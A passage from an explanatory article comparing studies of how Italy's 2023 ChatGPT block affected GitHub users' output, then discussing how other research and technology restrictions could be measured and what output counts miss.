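*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. That figure covers only releases (finished versions of software for others to download) by users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day 2.4% of those users published a release, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity did not fall significantly, and users who listed no organisation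 showed no clear effect.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days before and after the block. They found no significant change in overall output, although Italians closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks).

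People who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later did more without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise, and cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly. They also say ChatGPT may just have been a distraction. Models have since become much better at programming, so beginners might not benefit from losing one today.

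Many Italians looked for a way around the block. On the first working day, Google's standardised measure of searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points. Over the week, about 9% more people than expected used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' addresses. In their first paper, the researchers suggested that programmers had spent time evading the block instead of working. Successful evasion would also make the measured effect smaller than the effect of actually losing ChatGPT.

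A longer study reached a different result. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. They matched Italians with similar users in the other two countries and counted new projects, changes to code and proposed changes. Output fell by 6.4% during the block. Among the quarter of users who had joined most recently, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

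Bonabi and her co-authors reasonably argue that four days are too short to judge software development, but their own estimate already shows a fall of about 8% in the first week, so the short window cannot fully explain why the two studies' results differ. The studies also use different comparison countries, definitions of a beginner and measures of output. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly asked whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and her co-authors counted how much people did each week. The direction of the effect on beginners therefore remains uncertain.

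Two other results in *Beyond Code* are weaker than they look. The paper tests whether VPNs distorted its estimates by looking at the first week of the block alone, on the assumption that few people were using VPNs yet. But VPN searches had jumped on the first working day. *Beyond Code* also credits ChatGPT with a 9.6% increase in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code. This increase appeared after access returned, but knowledge sharing had not fallen significantly during the block, so something else may have caused the increase.

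### Measuring newer restrictions

Some restrictions from 2025 and 2026 would be harder to study this way. Anthropic shut down two models worldwide in June 2026, leaving no country with access to serve as a comparison. Economists could compare programmers who had relied on those models with programmers who used a competitor's, but people choose their tools, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

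The suspension of tuberculosis research is a better candidate. Researchers could trace citations to early papers on drug resistance in tuberculosis and compare them with citations in a similar field that the NIH did not suspend. Furman and colleagues used six years of data after Bush's decision, so an equally long study of the 2025 suspensions would have to run until 2031.

### The value of lost work and the harm prevented

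Researchers can use comparison groups to estimate how much work a ban stopped or moved, but not how valuable that work was. A citation counts the same whether the paper led to a treatment or to nothing. GitHub records a corrected typo and a repaired security flaw as one change each. The average Italian in *Beyond Code* recorded about six actions a week, so a 6.4% loss is about 0.4 actions, which could be trivial or serious. Counts of output also leave out added expenses. If a team built a second laboratory to comply with the stem cell limit and then published as many papers as before, the counts would show no loss.

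The benefits of a ban need separate evidence. The GitHub studies did not measure how many people used their new right to keep their data out of training, or whether fewer children saw unsuitable answers. For the stem cell limit, people disagree about what counts as a benefit. Someone who believes that destroying embryos is wrong would see the fall in the US share of papers on new lines as a success, though a patient hoping for a treatment would see it as a setback. But the Chinese and British shares of those papers each rose by about 17 percentage points in the same years, so some of the destruction that the policy was meant to discourage may have moved abroad.
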